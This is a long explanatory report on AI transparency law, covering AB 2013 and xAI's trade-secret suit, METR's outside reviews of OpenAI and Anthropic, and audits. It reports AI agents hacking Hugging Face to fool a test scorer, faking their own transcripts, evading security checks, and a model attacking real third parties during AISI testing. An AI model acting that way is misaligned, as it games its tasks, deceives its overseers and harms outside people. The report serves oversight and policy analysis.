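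Much of what she needs to judge the regulator is safe to publish. The AI Office could keep every test question secret and still publish which companies have filed frameworks and model reports, when each incident report arrived, and how many alerts and complaints it has received. It could also publish the short descriptions of redacted material that companies must supply at its request in formal proceedings. The procedural rules let companies mark the business secrets in a Commission decision, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish decisions with those parts removed. A decision on the summer's incidents could therefore show the public in detail, for the first time, what the AI Office knew and how it reasoned, but only if the Commission opens and completes a case.

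## Training-data disclosure and the trade-secret objection

SB 53 lets developers cut trade secrets from what they publish, so they have had little reason to ask a court whether a state can force them to reveal one. AB 2013, another California law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models and has no exception for trade secrets. That gave xAI a reason to sue, and it did so three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

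### What AB 2013 and the European template require

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially updated them since the start of 2022. It has no revenue or computing threshold, so it covers many companies that SB 53 does not. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

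A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary must cover 12 topics, which Popular AI (2026) describes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* They include the data's sources or owners, its types and amount, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The developer must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, when it collected the data, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

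A company could cover most of these topics in one sentence each. The law doesn't define "dataset" or say how high-level a summary can be, and in January the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that nobody had issued guidance on the level of detail. Some of this vagueness was a concession to opponents, who objected that the bill was vague, hard to comply with and did too little to protect trade secrets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later let developers give the amount of data in general ranges.

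The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. The European Commission's template for it, published in July 2025, asks for more detail about sources. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed material, providers have to say only whether they have licences and for what kinds of content. Because every company fills in the same form, readers can compare companies much more easily than they can with California's free-form summaries.

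### One summary, three readers

OpenAI's California summary is short and covers the company's systems as a group. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it dates the start of collection to around 2018. The table shows the summary alongside questions three readers might ask.

| Reader | Question | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
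| Novelist | Did OpenAI train on my book? | Nothing definite, since the book could be in the public data, the partners' data or neither |
| Novelist | If so, did it have a licence? | Only that some data came through partnerships |
| Privacy campaigner | Does the data include personal information? | Yes, by implication, because OpenAI describes steps to "reduce the amount" |
| Privacy campaigner | Can people keep their information out? | Users can opt out of training on their data |
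| Safety researcher | Did OpenAI remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon? | The list of sources can't show this |
| Safety researcher | Did the model see its test questions during training? | The list of sources can't show this either |

The privacy campaigner does best, but an opt-out for users doesn't obviously help someone whose details appear on a public website.

The safety researcher's first question is important. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a company has done it. But a company could address data cleaning in its AB 2013 disclosure by saying that it filters out harmful content, and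 the researcher would still not know which papers it had missed. A list of everything the company removed would answer her question, but it would also show someone who wanted to build a weapon what to read.

Other developers' summaries are not much better for these readers. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material and that some include personal information. Anthropic gives the most detail of the three developers, including some information about how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three summaries is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

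The novelist needs to be able to ask whether a model was trained on a particular book and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and found no policy that requires it. She can't reliably find out by prompting the model, because a model trained on a book may refuse or fail to recite it. Recitation isn't proof either, since researchers have shown that a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it.

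A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that companies couldn't realistically obtain it. This is a serious objection to requiring a complete list of works and their owners, because copyright arises without registration and the datasets are enormous. It is weaker against a search tool that lets an author look for her own text, although paraphrases and partial copies would still be hard to match.

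### xAI's case against the law

xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, published a summary of its own the day after it sued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). It names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI put it in a document titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the name SB 53 gives to a different disclosure, so the novelist might not think to look there. The company says the summary reveals no trade secrets but fears that California will demand more.

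xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that better data makes a better model, so developers spend heavily to find sources their rivals are not using. Suppose most developers train a legal model on the courts' own websites, and one finds a less obvious source with different material. If it has to name that source, its rivals can collect the same data without paying for the search. Rivals would also benefit from knowing how much of each kind of data it uses and how it cleans the data. xAI argues that even a mixture of public sources can be a trade secret if nobody else knows the mixture. It says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and security alerts, and notes that judges in copyright cases have ordered lawyers to keep OpenAI's training data confidential.

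The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. A trade secret, unlike a patent, does not survive publication, so xAI argues that forced disclosure destroys the property altogether, and California offers no compensation. xAI considers the taking worse because it began acquiring data in spring 2023, before the legislature introduced the bill in January 2024, and the bill applies to models released as far back as 2022.

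xAI's other main argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Musk's social media company had already had some success with this argument. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law that made such companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar content. xAI says that AB 2013 likewise compels speech on a subject the state has chosen, while sparing developers whose purposes the state prefers, such as aviation and defence. It adds that consumers care how well a model works, not how many data points went into it, so only competitors will benefit.

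Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to follow. PPC Land reports that xAI asks in its complaint whether a developer may give its source as "the Internet" or must name the Library of Congress.

California therefore faces a tradeoff. Consumers may learn almost nothing from a summary vague enough to protect every secret, as the novelist found, while a detailed one may help rivals more than customers. But some facts are useful to customers and nearly worthless to rivals. For example, users might care a great deal that a company trains on their conversations, though a competitor would gain little from knowing it.

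### California's answer and the ruling

California treats the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their biases and limits come from. It says the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The nonprofit LASST, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, supports the state. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label.

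Hattingh (2026) similarly argues in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that if xAI has invented a clever way to filter data, it can disclose the filtering without explaining the method. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in its market, which a company is free to leave. Hattingh considers that argument much weaker for models already released, because a developer can't go back and decide not to sell them.

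On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found xAI's pleadings on the property claim too abstract. xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, but it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

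On the speech claim, the judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers decide which model to use. Commercial speech receives less constitutional protection. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he said the evidence did not yet show whether the law went further than necessary, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. On the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

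xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the lower court has paused its proceedings in the meantime. Developers must still publish their summaries, and no court has finally decided whether the law is constitutional.

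### What the appeal could mean for safety disclosures

Which First Amendment test the Ninth Circuit applies could matter more than whether xAI wins. The likely consequences below draw on Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

| Test | What California must show | Who favours it | Likely effect on safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it | xAI | Nearly any disclosure law could be at risk |
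| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal | Companies would have firmer grounds to sue and cause delay |
| The *Zauderer* test, for factual statements about products | That the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and LASST | Existing laws would be fairly secure |

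Hattingh argues that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer than AB 2013 from the property argument because they exempt trade secrets and because the public has a more urgent interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing the contents of a dataset. Allowing developers to redact trade secrets therefore limits what outsiders can learn, but it also helps protect the laws they rely on from this challenge.

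The clause helps less against the speech argument, which applies whether or not the information is secret. Judge Bernal's reasoning may also fit safety documents less well. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform customers, but a safety framework is largely for people who may never use the product. A company also has to describe its own judgements about danger in the framework, which a court might find more like the social media reports than an ingredient label. California could reply that few state interests are more compelling than preventing catastrophe.

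A broad win for xAI could also lead legislatures to replace public disclosures with confidential reports to the government, so that officials would know as much as before but the public would know less. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make companies inform the public from laws that make them report to the government, and his concern about strict scrutiny was with the first kind.

Benjamin Rashkovich of LASST thinks the courts will probably favour California. He is a lawyer on that side of the case, but the March ruling gives his prediction some support.

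### How to test a claim about a secret

An outsider who doubts a trade-secret claim can't compare the hidden information with what competitors already know, and the company can't publicly prove the claim without revealing the secret. Hattingh analysed xAI's claim at length and found its value hard to assess for this reason. Under SB 53, the developer also makes the first, and often the only, decision about what to withhold.

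Indirect evidence can slightly weaken a trade-secret claim, for example if a rival publishes the same kind of information and suffers no harm. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which joined LASST's brief, argues along these lines that xAI has complied with AB 2013 without apparent harm to its business (S.T.O.P., 2026). But xAI published only a summary written to avoid revealing secrets, so its experience doesn't show how much harm a fuller disclosure would do.

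Courts are better equipped to handle secrecy claims because a judge can read disputed material in private, or let the other side's lawyers and experts examine it if they keep it confidential. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, writers who sued over copyright won permission to inspect OpenAI's training data. The novelist could learn far more this way than from any published summary, but she would have to sue, and other readers might never hear what she found. European officials can also make a company justify its secrecy claims in a formal case.

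Another remedy is to compensate companies for the trade secrets they must disclose. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the system at issue in *Monsanto*, where pesticide makers had to give a federal agency their data to get a product approved, and the agency could use that data in approving competitors' products. A company that wanted more money had to arbitrate the data's value before going to court. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, partly because the law gave them no way to claim compensation.

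Arbitration would require a company to put a value on its secret and defend the figure before someone who could examine the evidence, which might discourage weak claims. But xAI says its data is worth billions, and a state might give up on requiring disclosure if it could owe even a fraction of that. Musser also suggests that legislatures avoid promising secrecy for information that companies must submit to get a licence, so that officials can publish it later. Scholars disagree about whether this would defeat a property claim.

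### Three disclosure fallacies

Even if California wins, the summaries it requires may not achieve much. Shen and colleagues support transparency in principle but identify three mistakes that lawmakers make about data disclosure. Their paper dates from January, when AB 2013 had just taken effect, so much of their evidence comes from other industries.

The first mistake, which they call the *specification gap*, is that the law requires information that can't serve its stated purpose. They support this by comparing each purpose with the least disclosure that would achieve it. A general statement about copyright doesn't protect the novelist, and someone checking whether a dataset represents the population needs a large sample of the data. Safety documents have the same problem, since a summary of test results rarely lets an outsider show that a claim about a biological weapon is false.

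The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires of companies and what anyone makes them do. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well the United States polices those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court orders against misleading labels.

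Judging by that history, AB 2013 needs stronger enforcement than it has. The law names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own, so the state will probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, which carries small fines. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to do this work. A developer that admits using copyrighted books also risks a copyright suit far more expensive than those fines, so it may be cheaper to disclose too little. SB 53 is stronger because it names an enforcer and sets its own penalties, but it provides no routine way to check whether a safety claim is true. An honest account of a failed safeguard could likewise become evidence against the company.

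The third mistake, the *impact gap*, is to assume that accurate information will change what companies do. Readers may not understand it, as with the 50 disclosure forms that overwhelm American home buyers, or they may have no better product to choose. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies are unlikely to be punished for declaring too much. Google's statement that its data "may" include copyrighted works is similarly unhelpful, since it is true whatever the data contains.

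This applies only partly to safety documents. The resident can't protect herself from a dangerous model by choosing a different chatbot, so consumer pressure was never likely to help her much. She depends on people who can read the documents and hold a company accountable for them, as the Midas Project has tried to do. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to serve such intermediaries, including journalists, academics and nonprofits.

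## What reviewers with access to unpublished records add

Intermediaries can do more for the public if they can read what a company has not published. A reviewer who has seen the full test results or the missing paragraphs can tell readers whether the published version is accurate, even if she has promised not to repeat what she read. METR has done this for OpenAI and Anthropic. It publishes the terms of its access along with its findings, so readers can judge how far to rely on each review.

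### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate how its agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, and not to ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The last exclusion has looked more important since November, when California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

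Largely with the help of AI, the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up for themselves, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not experiment on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the company to hand over the right records.

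The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. By their second visit, they had about 285. They took 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they matched 99 of 100 messages to agents in the set, although six of the matches were less certain.

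Members of the public can't check a published report this way, because they have no second set of records to compare it with. The larger set of records also changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts.

### How the public account changed

OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, three weeks before it and METR published their reports on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' was 91.

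METR added that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also concluded that most of them were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, whereas early reports had suggested that they were looking for the test answers.

The test asked the agents to break into programs using a particular flaw, but in an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs that flaw could not be used. The agents soon worked out how to generate the code that would prove a successful break-in. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the code the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. This was largely why they attacked another company, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

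The earlier explanation was partly right. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as also interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The reviewers' findings on faked records also bear on whether California's deception category covered the attack. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made it look as though one command had run when something else had happened. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments. The agents wrote about fooling the scorer and very rarely about hiding from people, which supports OpenAI's argument that the agents were not deceiving the company. But the agents also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

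The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is one of the weaker ones. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't clearly identify this as deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied to it.

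OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside investigation informed its analysis. But the investigators did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

### Reading the redacted passages

METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to an audit of a published document. They cover the company's reports on sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. The company published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for future obligations, along with an internal review and one from METR.

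Anthropic showed METR the full text of its sabotage risk report, including everything it planned to remove from the public version. The cuts covered technical details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the cuts justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them accurately in the public version. METR thought one removed point mattered to the conclusion and asked for a public summary of it. Anthropic then added some information.

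The next review was more critical of Anthropic's reasons for its redactions. Anthropic had removed five passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) said that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would have added "operational security" to the reason for removing the public safety passage. It also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside, but that the redactions as a whole did not deprive the public of much.

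The resident lacked this kind of help when she faced a missing appendix and a one-line footnote. She still doesn't know what the five passages contain, but a reviewer with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic has read them and found the stated reasons for withholding them mostly fair. She can also ask Anthropic which passage METR meant and why the company hasn't published that part.

The assurance covers only the marked cuts. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared privately, some of which was important. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

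### Errors that came to light through access

In 2025 Anthropic's case relied partly on the model's written reasoning, which is less reliable evidence if training has rewarded or punished that reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake and found it because METR asked for details.

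The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a clearer case. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automating research. The system card had already disclosed that five of them originally gave other answers and that Anthropic had followed up with them. In March METR said that similar wording somewhat overstated the results. Any careful reader of the system card could have made that objection. By May Anthropic had given METR summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR then reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and called the published statement "not accurate".

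The objection concerned only one person out of 16, but it mattered because the survey was Anthropic's main evidence. No outsider could have raised it, because the fact that proved it was in private correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it removed the objection from an updated version of its review. METR (2026) put both versions online, so readers can see what the company had to change.

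METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions in all three reviews, but sometimes for different reasons. In May, METR accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research. The resident can cite this to argue that Anthropic published a conclusion it had not properly supported, but not that the conclusion was false.

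Readers can easily overestimate how much such a review verifies. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, welcomed the first one as an answer to people who ask what happens if developers lie about safety testing, and credited METR with verifying Anthropic's confidential claims. METR itself claimed less. It was able to interview only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, and it could not directly check the company's estimates of computing power. In the 2026 review, it also withdrew some objections after Anthropic answered them privately, so readers cannot see the answers that satisfied it.

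### Two accounts of one test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, among other work. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents had been acting against real people and organizations.

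Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 attempts to hack third parties. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In August it did not yet know when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, which left open the charitable explanation that the model thought it was playing a game.

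Both organizations published fuller accounts in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

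Anthropic had an incentive to blame the institute for running the test with the internet on and the safeguards off, and the institute had an incentive to blame the model. Instead, the institute disclosed its risky settings and Anthropic criticized its own product, which makes both accounts more believable. A reader can reasonably conclude that the test was set up badly and that the model also behaved badly. A reader who had only one account might have suspected its author of shifting the blame.

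The accounts are not fully independent. Both concern the records of the same test, so an error in those records could mislead both organizations. The replay is also limited, because a model may not believe a statement that its target is real. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

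The incident also shows that reviewers can need oversight themselves. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, defended the experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

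### Compulsory audits in Illinois

All these reviews took place because an organization agreed to them. Illinois's SB 315, the frontier AI law it passed in 2026, will instead require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law sets requirements for the auditor's independence, and the public will get a summary of the audit and a redacted report.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied, not whether its framework is good enough. Such checks would strengthen consistency objections, which often fail for lack of evidence about what happened inside a company. If a system card doesn't mention a test that the developer promised in its framework, an auditor could look for the records. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, an auditor could have found out whether the company had assigned tiers internally but not published them.

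A compliance audit would do less to address the other objections. METR's most useful criticism of the staff survey was that its questions could not rule out a serious risk. If a framework said only that the company would consult its staff, an auditor could confirm only that it had done so. An audit of OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels would also be very easy to pass. Annual audits therefore give companies another reason to write vague frameworks.

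A yearly audit would also rarely inform the decision whether to release a particular model. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and at that pace the audit would report on several models after the public had been using them for months. It could still deter a company from skipping a step, and its findings could support a complaint to the attorney general.

### What makes an outside review credible

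The companies' control over METR's work varied a good deal.

| Review | Unpublished material | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Full report, written answers, one staff interview | Reviewed the text before publication but changed nothing |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Full report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto publication; METR rephrased one point |
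| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and other internal evidence | Could veto publication; removed nothing |
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Transcripts, message board, talks with nine researchers | Could remove any non-public information except the general terms of access |

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that the report shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI could cut the text, limit the scope and refuse future access. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that even a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

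The replies are right that the investigators' findings were valuable, but the critic identified a real weakness. OpenAI could have stopped cooperating after the first two days, when the investigators had a small set of transcripts and did not know about the faked records. A reviewer needs the right to keep requesting material until she can test whether it is complete. Anthropic has since offered better terms in one respect, signing an agreement that gave METR wide access for eight weeks to investigate four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's models to the internet during tests.

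Confidentiality is easier to defend, since companies would show reviewers very little without it. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report contained more than 100. But METR paraphrased others, marked the paraphrases, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about that, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

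A veto over publication is harder to justify than redactions because it lets a company suppress a review's conclusions as well as confidential information, and readers would see only the reviews that companies were happy to publish. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the review that it was happening, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR says it wants to limit future companies' control to redactions.

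The need for access seems to threaten METR's independence more than money does. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits on the investigation. It acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with developers, and that worries about discouraging them from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. In October it also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, so the relationship has not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, but an auditor that depends on a developer's fees could face similar pressure.

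Illinois will also need enough qualified auditors. METR had to leave much of its OpenAI investigation to an unreliable AI model, and it says it lacks expertise in some fields, including biological weapons. Checking compliance is often simpler than judging a scientific argument, and the state has given auditors more than a year to prepare. But they will still need to know enough biology to tell whether a developer ran the biology test it promised in its framework.

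The shortage of expertise directly affects the resident. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an analysis of the Mythos 5.1 system card, points out that Anthropic gave outside groups a nearly final version of the model to assess other dangers, but has not disclosed any independent assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so for the next.

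## The argument over whether disclosure is enough

Audits, subpoenas and invited reviews have each revealed facts that developers' publications left out. People who work on AI policy draw different conclusions from this. Some think a disclosure law is the right place to start, while others call it too weak without minimum safety standards. Others worry that disclosure backfires, and some scholars doubt that information alone gives the public much power. An older American law on toxic chemicals provides some evidence on each view.

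### Disclosure as a source of evidence

California's working group started from what an international scientific report calls the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave it no time to act. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group proposed rules that produce evidence as they operate, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. Legislators could use that evidence to write later rules.

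The group called its approach "trust but verify". Trust is reasonable because developers know the most about their own models, but the group gave historical reasons to verify as well. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on those dangers. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group argued that governments could have acted sooner if they had known what these companies knew. It was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

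Singer and colleagues apply this reasoning to SB 53 and call the law "a critical first step." They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their support is not independent of the working group's, because Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and contributed to the later report, has since joined Anthropic.

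There are signs that disclosure laws do lead to stronger ones. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but Illinois passed a law requiring them within a year of the passage of California's SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the Illinois bill (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity.

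The best reply is that SB 53 produced little of the evidence behind these changes, so even if disclosure is a good first step, it can fail to collect the evidence needed for the second. OpenAI made its request a month after the Hugging Face breach, which did not become public through the law. California also enacted much more of the "trust" than of the "verify". The working group wrote that transparency is "often insufficient" and needs separate means of verification, but the legislature removed the audits that would have provided one.

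### Disclosure without minimum standards

Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, Wiener said that the industry's voluntary commitments were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

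SB 53 makes some of those commitments enforceable, but critics object that the developer still decides which dangers to test for, what result would be alarming, and whether its model has passed. Publishing these decisions lets people see them but does not limit what the company may decide. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener himself told a hearing that the bill was "very light touch", although he meant this as reassurance.

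The criticism has continued since the law took effect. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set minimum standards for published frameworks and have the government check that developers meet them. Its 2026 blueprint would cover only a handful of well-resourced developers.

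The resident currently has no outside standard to support her objection about adequacy. A legal minimum would give her one, and she could then argue that a company had set its threshold for biological weapons illegally high.

Opponents answer that nobody yet knows what the minimum should be. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that other critics feared the bill's threshold would become obsolete as training methods improved. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues more broadly against approving AI models as the government approves drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can measure its risks, but a language model can respond to a nearly endless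 range of inputs in ways nobody has anticipated. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) raises the practical objection that the Illinois statute requires an audit by a profession that does not exist.

These are good reasons not to write detailed test scores into a statute. They are weaker reasons not to require minimum procedures, such as having a developer say before a test what result would stop a release. If nobody can measure a model's risks well, there is also little reason to trust a company's assurance that they are low. Newsom's complaint about size applies equally to the law he later signed, which also uses a computing threshold.

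### When disclosure does harm

The working group acknowledged that security and competition are real arguments against transparency. Redaction is the usual answer to both, and it works reasonably well if someone other than the developer can review the redactions.

Industry has also objected to the cost. In 2025 OpenAI warned Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems and thinks expensive rules could give established developers a "moat" against competitors. But Kimura was talking about the monitoring and security that OpenAI now wants the state to require, which cost far more than writing a document. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, so the objection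 has little force against the current law.

The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets, but its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated disclosure. John Bailey, who wrote it, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and concludes that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. He credits this approach with holding developers to safety commitments, and objects instead to prescriptive rules.

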